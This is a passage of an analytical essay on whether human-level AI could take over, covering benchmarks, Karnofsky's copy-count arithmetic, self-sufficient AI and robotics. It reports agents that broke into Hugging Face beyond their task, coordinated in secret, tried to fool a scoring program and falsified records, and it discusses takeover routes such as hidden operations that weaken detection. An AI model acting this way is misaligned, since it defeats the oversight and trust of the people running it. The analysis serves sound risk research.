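Toner thinks AI is already very good at building a relationship with one person through text. She expects a long delay before it can match an experienced executive on a video call with several people who have different goals. This difference matters in a takeover because recruiting a helper online takes the skill AI seems to have, while holding together a group of officers, officials and business owners takes the one she thinks will come later. In Mertens and colleagues' study of workplace tasks, AI did slightly better on written sales tasks than on the average task, but none of the sales tasks required a conversation.

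Toner's main example of planning over weeks is Project Vend, in which Anthropic had a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its office in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set prices and discussed orders with employees. But it didn't take an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It once told someone it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

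Toner describes another experiment, in which several models competed to sell merchandise online. They made some sales, which she finds impressive. But Google's Gemini model attributed its problems to faults in the website when it had mostly failed to click in the right places. A strategist who can't tell his own mistakes from other people's will draw the wrong lessons from setbacks. These results are from 2025, however, so they are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do with the same shop.

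### Ordinary remote work is behind

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how much real freelance work AI can do from beginning to end. It consists of 240 projects that professionals had already done, in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

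In October 2025, the best AI agent successfully completed 2.5 percent of freelance projects. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* still reported that AI failed at more than 95 percent of such projects. By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The evaluators could judge only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model, but it would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed all the others. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also ranks two other new models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, above every earlier model.

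A score of 16 percent is far from most work, but it may understate how well AI can do desk jobs in general. Many of the projects require an AI to look at images and operate specialist software, which current agents do badly. GPT-5.5, for example, used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its actual 3D model was flawed. But the benchmark also leaves out projects that involve physical work, direct contact with clients or results that take a long time to evaluate, and some of those would be even harder.

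OpenAI has its own benchmark of professional tasks, GDPval. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that results from OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety differ greatly depending on what a task contains and how much context comes with it. A model may write a good report when given all the facts but fail when it has to work out which facts it needs.

### The results side by side

| Skill | Measure | Result | Main limitation |
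|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: breaking in | AISI's Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs | No security team fighting back |
| Hacking: avoiding detection | Irregular's evasion challenges, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 52% | One company's selection of challenges |
| AI research | Anthropic's share of research work done with only high-level supervision, August 2026 | 26% | The company measured itself |
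| Research planning and other office work | Epoch's own tasks, October 2026 | Best models: 65% of requirements | Work still not acceptable |
| Persuasion | Written sales tasks in Mertens and colleagues' study, models up to 2025 | 62.6% usable without edits | No conversation, nobody resisting |
| Running a business | Project Vend, 2025 | Sold goods at a loss | One shop and an old model |
| Ordinary remote work | Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 16.1% of projects | Mostly design and media work |

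The percentages in the table measure different things. The Epoch score counts requirements within a task, whereas the Remote Labor Index counts whole projects. An AI that met 65 percent of the requirements of every project would probably pass none of them, because clients need the whole project done. Anthropic's 26 percent depends on which work the company chose to give to AI, so it isn't a success rate. The table therefore doesn't show that AI is better at sales than at avoiding detection.

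Researchers can compare models more reliably on the same test. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best freelance score rose more than sixfold in under a year. But the tests in the table used different models from different months, and a company may have improved one skill since anyone last measured another. Scores also depend on the judging method. On the Remote Labor Index, AI judges ranked the new models in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human judges did.

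Some conclusions hold despite these problems. AI that can work its way through a well-protected network without help still fails at most freelance projects, so AI will very likely reach a professional level in hacking before it does in most other work. Its skill at AI research also seems to be improving quickly, though its judgment lags behind its coding. The evidence on long-term planning is old and limited, but it suggests that AI is weak at it, and the causes of uneven skills also give a reason to expect this.

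### A skill that leads and a skill that lags

The argument only needs AI to reach human level in the four skills by the time it can do most work, so a skill that is ahead supports it. If AI can hack as well as professionals when it can do a fifth of the economy's work, it should still be able to when it can do most of the economy's work. The concern about a large gap in hacking ability is therefore much weaker than it was a year ago.

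Being far ahead in one skill doesn't make up for being far behind in the others, however. Suppose a takeover requires getting into a network, staying there unnoticed and knowing what to do with the access. An AI that is ten times better than any human at getting in but hopeless at the rest will fail. Adding more copies helps only if the copies can do something about the weakness. A thousand copies won't help, for example, if they all misjudge a general in the same way.

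People can often work around a weakness, though. A company with a brilliant engineer who can't write can hire an editor. An AI with poor judgment could look for human accomplices to plan for it, or rely on hacking and avoid plans that need much judgment. Toner expects people and AI to work together for a long time, with people covering the areas where AI is weak. A few people might use such a partnership to seize power. But if they made the important decisions and could still stop the AI, they would be in control, so it would not be an AI takeover.

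A lagging skill counts against the takeover argument only if a takeover requires that skill and the AI has no substitute for it. Long-term planning is the best candidate. An AI that can't do bookkeeping can pay a bookkeeper, but it needs some judgment of its own to choose accomplices and notice when they are deceiving it. Stealth is another good candidate while people can still shut the AI down. Neither skill will necessarily lag for long, and a gap that closes before AI can do most jobs doesn't count against the argument.

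### Whether AI research would fill the gaps

Many people who expect the gaps to close think AI will close them itself. Once AI can do AI research, they argue, it can work on whatever it is still bad at. Bostrom made a similar point about an AI that uses a few skills to build the others. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AI might remove its own weaknesses this way. Toner gives this idea as a typical example of expecting unevenness to go away. She says it might be right, but each of the causes she lists gives a reason for doubt.

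Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, make the strongest argument that AI could advance quickly. They examine an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do AI research build systems that are better at it, and years of progress happen in months or less. They expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and is very valuable to AI companies.

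Their model describes software quality, *A*, and the amount of research labor, *E*:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) · *E*^λ.

Here λ describes how much research speeds up when labor is added, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labor, so *E* grows with *A*. Progress then speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of this ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In two of the three, the uncertainty range extends below 1.

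With average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. A gap between two skills that would take two years to close at today's pace would then close in about ten weeks.

But the calculation begins only when AI can do *all* AI research. It also leaves out limits on computing power and data, and training runs can take three months or more. Redwood Research's post argues that most research at AI companies is hard to check or requires new ideas. Much of it requires expensive experiments, or judgment about which experiments to run and what the results mean. According to the post, AI is at least several years from matching top researchers at this, at the current rate of progress. So AI's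 poor judgment, which people hope automated research will fix, is also one of the obstacles to automating that research.

The same author puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 percent, but he thinks that even partial automation, in the form of fast engineers with mediocre judgment, would speed up research considerably. Human researchers could supply the ideas. Such a team could most easily fix weaknesses that are quick to test, such as clicking the wrong button on a website.

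Fixing other weaknesses depends on events outside the computer. Suppose that teaching AI to plan political campaigns would take two years of research and another year of waiting to see how real campaigns turn out. Making the research ten times faster would cut the total from 36 months to 14.4, but even making it a hundred times faster would leave the total above 12 months. Simulations could replace some of the waiting, as they did when AI learned Go by playing against itself. But the rules of Go are known exactly, while the accuracy of a simulated parliament would be limited by how well its designers understand politicians.

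Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains, such as cybersecurity and mathematics, long before it does so in general. On present evidence, automated research would probably shorten the gaps between skills, closing them first where skills are easy to test. That makes it hard to rely on a lagging skill to keep us safe for decades, but AI could still lack some of the skills needed for a takeover when it first becomes able to do most jobs.

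### Skills that developers withhold or remove

Developers can also make AI uneven on purpose. A company might sell a model that does most office work but refuses to help with hacking. Its customers would see a large gap in the model's skills, but the model might still be able to hack.

GPT-6 Astra shows the difference between what a model tends to do and what it can do. OpenAI tested whether the model would go beyond its authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This was the developer's own test of one kind of situation, and even a perfect result would not measure the model's abilities. When AISI switched off the safeguards and asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a network, the model succeeded in every attempt it was able to finish.

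A withheld skill therefore counts toward takeover capability, which depends on what an AI could do if it tried. Withholding a skill can still prevent harm, by stopping criminals from using it or by making a takeover attempt easier to notice. But restrictions on customers don't necessarily apply to copies that a company runs for itself. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to work separately on hacking tests, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board. Anyone who stole a model could also try to remove its safeguards.

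If a developer removes a skill, the AI can't use it even with every safeguard off. In principle, the developer could leave material about hacking out of the training data, or train the model until it could no longer hack. Such an AI could still do nearly all the economy's work, because hackers and AI researchers earn a tiny share of wages. It would be a counterexample to the joint-arrival premise because it could do most jobs but would lack a takeover skill.

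Takeover skills are hard to remove because they overlap with ordinary ones. The models used knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography to get through Zero Energy, and people who build and repair networks need much of the same knowledge. An AI that knew none of it would be a poor software engineer. Removing persuasion would be harder still, since teachers, managers and nurses persuade people every day. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to keep programming skill in their models, and if one company removed it, its competitors could still keep it.

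A removed skill might also come back. An AI that could learn new jobs from instructions and practice might learn hacking in the same way, and one that could do AI research might train a successor that could hack. To find out whether a skill is gone, testers would have to switch off the safeguards, give the model good tools and try to teach it the skill again. If the model became a competent hacker after a week of training, removing the skill would have delayed a capable attacker by only about a week.

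## Ask whether human-level skill is enough to win

The people who program, plan, sell or test network security for a living have never taken over the world, so it is hard to see why AI that only matches their skill could. Karnofsky answers that a company with one human-level AI could run an enormous number of copies of it. He also supposes that all the copies work toward the same goal, which the world's programmers and salespeople have never done.

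### Karnofsky's calculation

In his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power it would take to train and run an AI capable of transforming the economy. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. He assumes that the AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 FLOP, and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. Once training is over, the owner can use the same computers to run copies:

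1. Dividing 10^30 FLOP by 10^14 FLOP per second gives 10^16 seconds of running time.
2. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 317 million years.
3. The owner could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year each.
4. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, so the copies would equal about 6 percent of them. Karnofsky gives a range of 5 to 10 percent.

The copies would also work longer hours. A copy running all year would work 8,760 hours, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. So 317 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time employees.

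Karnofsky treats this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and could look for ways to run more copies on the ones they already had. He thinks their number could quickly reach the billions.

The result depends heavily on how cheap a copy is to run. Karnofsky's figure is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. With the central estimate and the same training run, the owner could run only 32 million copies. (He points out that using *all* the report's central estimates would give more copies, since training would then take more computing power too, but the AI would arrive later.)

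The first AI able to do most jobs might also be very wasteful. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discuss an agent that can plan a wedding reliably only by triple-checking everything, which makes it slow and expensive. If human-level work took a hundred times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, his estimate of 317 million copies would fall to about 3 million. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is mostly skeptical about AI takeover, doesn't expect high costs to last long.

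### The calculation with real computers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day on OpenAI's computers in October 2025. It then uses two methods to estimate how many tokens correspond to a day of human work. One uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The other uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour.

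The table compares these results with Karnofsky's. Its second row repeats his calculation for an imaginary training run that used all of OpenAI's 2025 hardware for three months. The first, second and last rows count copies that run around the clock, and the others count eight-hour working days.

| Estimate | Computing power | Cost of one worker | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's scenario for 2036 | 10^30 FLOP, used over a year | 10^14 FLOP a second | 317 million |
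| Three-month training run on OpenAI's 2025 hardware | 2 × 10^27 FLOP, used over a year | 10^14 FLOP a second | 650,000 |
| Epoch AI, speed of thought | 19 trillion tokens a day | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, software tasks | 19 trillion tokens a day | 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI, computing power of a brain | 10^25 FLOP a day | 10^15 FLOP a second | 100,000 |

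Epoch AI combines its first two methods to estimate about 7 million AI workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks GPT-5 could do, so they could not have replaced 7 million human employees.

Karnofsky's guess about how much computation a copy needs is consistent with Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5. His assumption comes to 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per hour of human work, and by those figures GPT-5 used between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17. His scenario has far more copies mainly because it assumes far bigger computers. OpenAI's 2025 hardware would have taken about 120 years to perform 10^30 FLOP at the rate it ran models.

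Companies are building such computers quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, which says the current buildout could support more AI agents than the US has workers. An agent may do much less than a worker, so this doesn't confirm Karnofsky's figure. But a human-level AI that arrived in the next few years could plausibly have millions of copies from the start, and hundreds of millions soon after.

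### What copies and speed can do

China and India each have more than 1.4 billion people, along with armies, factories and land, and neither could take over the world. A workforce of 317 million AI copies couldn't do so through size alone. Its advantage would have to come from the kind of work that copies do well.

Copies help most when a job divides into many separate attempts and success is easy to recognize. Suppose one attempt to find a weakness in a piece of software has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, a thousand of them have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and five thousand have a 99 percent chance. Attempts by copies of the same model aren't fully independent, so the real chances would be lower, and they would be zero if the model could never find the weakness. Copies help much less with strategy, because a strategist can't try a thousand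 plans for a takeover and keep the best.

Some work also has to happen in order. Suppose that a share *s* of a project must happen in sequence and that *N* workers divide the rest perfectly among themselves. The project then goes

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

times as fast as it would with one worker. If *s* is 5 percent, a hundred workers finish it about 17 times as fast, and a million workers finish it 20 times as fast. The other 999,900 workers add almost nothing. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* argues that limits of this kind could delay a "technological singularity", or runaway technological progress, even if AI supplied millions of researchers.

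Faster workers can finish the sequential part of a project sooner, which extra copies can't do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At ten times human speed, a million copies could finish the project 200 times as fast as one person, if all the work was thinking. If human investigators spent a week deciding whether a strange log entry was an attack, a copy running at 100 times human speed would have the equivalent of almost two years to prepare for their decision.

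Running more copies leaves less computing power to run each one faster. Hardware that could run 7 million copies at human speed could run at most 700,000 at ten times that speed, even if the faster copies are no less efficient. Speed also helps little when the copies have to wait for a factory, a court or a human accomplice. Amodei mentions that the physical world and other software may slow them down.

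Amodei compares these copies to a country of 50 million geniuses and thinks such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". But he defines the geniuses as smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. Someone who agrees with him about geniuses can still doubt that the same number of ordinary employees could take over.

Karnofsky's workers are also more skilled than typical workers. On Cold Takes he says they might have the skills of unusually highly paid people, such as scientists and software engineers. In Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he describes AI as capable as "the most capable humans", then says that AI systems could be no more capable than people and still win because "there could be more of them". The most useful version of the coverage premise guarantees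 only the skill of a typical worker in each job.

The difference matters most for problems that need an unusual idea. A million average researchers can run many more experiments than a hundred excellent ones, but they may all keep running the wrong kind. This is less of a problem for Karnofsky's argument about hacking, because each copy could try a different target. So extra copies would help AI most with hacking, where it is already ahead, and less with strategy.

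### Managing a million workers

A commodity trading firm that hired a million people in one day would mostly create confusion. Someone would have to decide what each person did and in what order, and stop them from undoing one another's work. If each supervisor could manage ten people, a million workers would need 111,111 supervisors in six layers. A misunderstanding near the top could spoil the work of thousands.

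How hard it is to coordinate many copies of an AI depends on the work. A million copies can fairly easily watch one security camera each, because none of them needs to know what the others see. Designing a new weapon together is much harder. Research is somewhere in between, since many experiments can run separately but someone has to decide what the results mean.

Copies could do the supervising too, and they could read long reports faster than human managers and better predict how other copies would understand an instruction. Amodei expects copies to work together much as people do, with some groups specially trained for particular tasks. Companies want to use large numbers of agents, so they will probably build the software to organize them. By the time AI can do most jobs, it may be able to use an organization that people designed for ordinary business.

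### Who controls the computers

In Karnofsky's calculation, the 317 million copies run on computers owned by someone else, who decides what they work on and can turn them off. The copies could do an enormous amount of work without any control over what it was for.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, emphasizes this distinction between what an AI can do and its power to change the world around it. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, can transform the world, but people and organizations are responsible for how that happens. They think people can keep very capable AI from acquiring dangerous power.

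In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan gives the example of people worrying about an AI that could run a successful company. A company needs an advantage over its competitors to succeed. If one copy of an AI is good at running companies, competitors can use other copies, and the advantage disappears. Whether an AI is able to run a successful company, or to take over the world, therefore depends on its position relative to everyone else as well as its skill.

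Cotra agrees that such abilities are relative, but the example worries her. She thinks that once every company uses AI, a chief executive who ignores its advice will lose to one who follows it, and people might remain in charge in name only. Narayanan thinks the world is heading that way, but he expects the change to take decades and compares it to the way companies came to depend on the internet. The scenario matters for Karnofsky's argument because AI gains power as well as ability without having to seize anything, since owners hand over control when it is profitable.

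Karnofsky also describes how copies might get power that nobody meant to give them. They would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers without anyone shutting them down. Human allies might officially own it, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognize. Or the copies might stay on their developer's servers and pretend to still be doing their jobs. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and human supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

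Karnofsky says this could happen even if people ran very few copies of human-level AI. An escaped copy could rent computers, make money and rent more, with little competition for the machines. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

But an escaped copy would start with one worker's output, and other people would own nearly all the chips. Even a leading AI developer may not own the chips it uses, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks users separately from owners. So an AI that had secretly gained control of a developer might still need to keep the company's suppliers happy. The calculation of 317 million copies shows how many workers an AI could have *after* it controlled the computers, but gives no reason to think the AI could get control of them.

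### When the defenders have AI too

If attackers can run millions of copies, so can governments, banks and security companies. Narayanan thinks we should build defenses on the assumption that every model will be able to escape and copy itself. He wants people to face weak versions of the problem first, so that their defenses improve along with the models. He thinks the dangerous case is one where strict controls prevent every small incident until a very strong model gets out.

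He also says he would change his mind if stronger AI helped attackers in cybersecurity more than defenders, because there might then be a level of ability at which people should slow down. In April 2025 he saw no evidence of this. He wanted regular contests with automated systems on both sides, like the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA ran until 2016. AISI's 2026 tests can't settle whether stronger AI helps attackers more, because they had no security team defending.

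Karnofsky argues that rival AI systems would not keep one another in check if the defenders' systems sided with the attackers. Cotra makes the same point to Narayanan, arguing that if AI systems share goals that conflict with ours, they may work together to undermine human control, so we can't rely on some of them to restrain the others.

The defenders' systems could do enough damage without joining the attack. A security system would only have to overlook a few intrusions. People who stopped trusting their AI could turn it off, but they would have to fight without it. Karnofsky expects that they would struggle to get any value out of their computers and robots, while the attackers kept using theirs.

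So the answer depends heavily on which AI systems "if the AI tried" refers to. Karnofsky supposes that AI systems coordinate against humans, which puts nearly all the AI in the world on one side. The defenders would then lack their best tools from the start, and ordinary human-level skill might well be enough to defeat them. If only the copies of one company's model try, they face every other company's AI as well as every government, and human-level skill would probably not be enough unless that company was far ahead of the others.

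The systems are more likely to end up on one side if they go wrong for the same reasons. Suppose four companies each supply a quarter of the world's AI, and each company's systems have a 10 percent chance of being willing to join an attack. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least three of the four join is about 0.4 percent. But if their willingness to join would come from a flaw in a training method that all four use, the chance could be close to 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it would be safer for developers to train their systems in different ways.

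In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky describes a good outcome in which developers use huge numbers of human-level copies to work out how to make AI safe and to measure which systems are dangerous. Safe systems then outnumber dangerous ones, much as law-abiding people outnumber criminals, so the large number of copies that makes a takeover look possible would also make it easier to prevent.

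### What the agents did in July 2026

People debating whether copies would cooperate had little evidence until recently, but the attack on Hugging Face provides some. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it chose the dates they could look at and could remove confidential details from their report.

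OpenAI had started tens of thousands of separate agents on the hacking test, and some of their tasks were accidentally impossible. An agent with one of these tasks found a way to leave messages where other agents would see them, and within three hours 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of them tried to find a way to cheat by fooling the program that scored the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that program worked. Their reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned task.

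These agents soon organized themselves. One with a large budget took over an earlier agent's notes and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about 10 percent of all the assignments on the message board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. The agents also developed signals for claiming a job, putting it on hold or vetoing it.

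Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Sometimes another agent had pressured them to do it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time.

This is good evidence for one of Karnofsky's assumptions. Copies can find one another, divide up work and make sacrifices for a shared project without being trained for that particular project, even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. Different models can also work together. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the work and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. But both models came from one company, so the incident is weak evidence that AI from rival companies would cooperate.

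The agents also made a big mistake together. Within hours they had found a way to work out the answer to any of their tasks, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have handed in their answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the nonexistent check, and adding more agents didn't correct the error.

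The group was also easy to stop. The agents had shown plenty of ability, but they didn't control the computers they ran on. Early on July 12 a large share of them, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents' control ended the runs. The next day Hugging Face locked out the rest. By then the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scoring program.

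People didn't respond very effectively, however. OpenAI had begun a security investigation on July 5, after agents caused an outage by overloading an internal system. It paused some tests, cleared the messages that earlier agents had left, and restarted its experiments on July 7. Within a day, agents were messaging one another again. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that people would keep using AI after such incidents.

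Coordinating a takeover would be harder than what these agents did. They each sent about 58 messages and files on average. At that rate, a million agents would send about 58 million, far too many for each agent to read, so they would depend much more on layers of supervisors. They would also face defenders most of the time, whereas these agents worked for days before anyone locked them out. These agents also had an obvious common interest, since many were stuck on impossible tasks in the same test. Millions of copies doing different jobs for different owners might not have one.

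A takeover would also require secrecy, which these agents seldom attempted. Wijk and colleagues found false entries about what an agent had done in about 7 percent of the records they examined, but the ones they noticed were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scoring program. According to Greenblatt, the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators might have missed more careful falsification, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

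Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, draws a much more alarming conclusion than the joint report. Six months earlier, AI developers had reported single agents cheating by altering a test or looking up its answers. Compared with that, she writes, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company.

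Her fraction is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale for how close agents are to a takeover. She also largely measures how many agents cooperate, how ambitious their goals are and how much they deceive. More cooperation and ambition would make a takeover attempt more likely, but they wouldn't show that it could succeed.

In her account of what might happen next, the hidden operation would recruit newer and more capable models as the company built them, and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents would gradually come to control the company and its future models. By then, governments and armies might depend on those models. The agents would already control the AI that defenders were using, so they wouldn't have to defeat defenders who had AI of their own.

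AI with human-level skill would have a better chance of taking over this way than by openly fighting the whole world. But the agents would have to stay hidden for months or years from people who now have a strong reason to look for them, and the best evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is much worse at avoiding detection than at breaking in. The agents would also have captured only one company, so governments that bought AI from several developers, and used each developer's AI to check the others', would still have some defenders the agents didn't control.

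## Ask whether the AI could do without people

An AI that can do only computer work depends on people to operate power stations, replace broken parts and build data centers. If everyone stopped working, the AI would lose its electricity long before its chips wore out. AI Impacts points out that the chips last about five to seven years, and that making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world.

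An AI that took over would still need someone or something to run the infrastructure it depends on. It might use robots, or it might rely on people who need the same infrastructure. Similarly, a general who captures a city can usually find someone to run the waterworks, because the people who know how to run it also need water.

### Self-sufficient AI

Writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI. The milestone is reached when AI systems and their chips, factories, power stations and robots could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

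Just to stay switched on, such a population would have to repair and eventually replace its power supply and buildings. It could make some extra copies by improving its software so that more of them fit on the same chips. To grow much further, it would need robots that could do a long chain of physical work:

1. Mine high-purity quartz.
2. Turn the quartz into silicon wafers.
3. Etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines.
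4. Construct buildings to hold the chips.
5. Build new power sources to run them.

Each step requires machines, and the machines require parts, metals and transport, so it is hard to say where the chain ends.

Self-sufficiency also depends on how widely people have deployed the AI. Suppose an AI could do every job in the chain, but people still built and maintained the power plants. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the power failed. Cotra expects companies to automate this kind of remaining work within a couple of years, because doing so would make their production faster and cheaper. She thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

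An AI population could survive without people before it was self-sufficient by Cotra's definition, which requires that it can keep growing. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she defines "adequacy" as the point when machines could produce something in a sector without people, however slowly. Farm machinery hasn't reached it, because it would harvest nothing if all the farmers left. For an example of surviving without growing, an AI population might run on 6 million chips that last six years each, but be able to make only half a million new ones a year. It would shrink to 3 million chips and stay there, as long as it could also maintain its factories and power supply.

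### Why Lee expects a much longer wait

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robotics, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median forecast is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

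Lee is cautious because of his experience with simpler robots. Six years earlier, he visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch along sidewalks, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that the need for repairs and human help, along with thin profits, slowed their spread, even though the basic machine worked.

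Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots have good enough hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra thinks that software limits robots more than their bodies do. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after someone redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

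Durability seems the more serious problem. A human body can work for decades, whereas Lee imagines a prototype robot that needs repairs after a few days. No company would buy a robot that had to go back to the factory every week. An AI that had taken over might not care about profit, but it would still need enough working robots to repair the broken ones.

Lee also worries about tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn on the job and never write down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will probably have trained AI on these tasks by then, because automating them is profitable. If they haven't, she argues, a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

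Lee isn't sure that automating a chip factory would be so profitable. He expects that machines already do most of its routine work, and that replacing the remaining staff would save their salaries without making the factory much faster. Cotra answers that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC, the leading manufacturer, can make. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that they lack experts more than physical labor. Cotra's argument about profit is convincing for chip factories but weaker for a small supplier of an obscure component, where she relies on general-purpose robots that could learn almost any physical job.

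Much of the disagreement concerns the last few percent of the work. Lee expects specialized robots to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, with a person nearby to do the rest. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. If the number is 50 million, automating 99 percent of their work would still leave work for 500,000 people. To reduce that to 5,000, the AI would have to automate 99.99 percent. The remaining people would also have to be in the right places, since a person in Taiwan can't clear a blockage in a Chilean mine.

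Cotra mentions that a superintelligent AI might do without robots by directing laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. This possibility adds little support to the argument that AI able to do most jobs could take over, because inventing such machines would require far more ability than a typical biologist has.

### What robots can do in unfamiliar places

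A robot that maintains a power grid has to handle buildings and faults it has never seen. In September 2026 the robotics company Figure tested its humanoids on a much easier version of this problem, housework in 30 unfamiliar homes. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds using the Helix 2.5 model. They completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent when using a similar model that had not first learned from Figure's data on human behavior.

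These are the company's own figures, and it chose the tasks. But such a large gain from training supports Cotra's view that software is a major limitation. So does a demonstration in which Huh, Gu and colleagues (*HomeBody*, 2026) connected OpenAI's Astra model to a humanoid robot with a library of ready-made movements. The robot cleaned up a kitchen that it had never seen and that the system had not been trained for. When someone asked for medicine that was out of view, the robot fetched some.

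Robots' results are more uneven on fine work with the hands. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested robot-control programs on object layouts hidden from them, using depth images from a simulator. After a round of improvement, the programs fastened screws 82 percent of the time, up from 9 percent, but they plugged in a charger only 23 percent of the time and inserted a key only 18 percent. Robots that failed this often at electrical work couldn't keep the power on for long.

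Success in one building may not carry over to another, either. *HomeLoop* (2026) describes simulated household tests of several AI models, including Google's Gemma. On the same tasks, Gemma succeeded 60 percent of the time in the main house but only 42 percent in ten other homes. In seven of the eight other homes with a cooking task, it turned off the stove while a resident was cooking.

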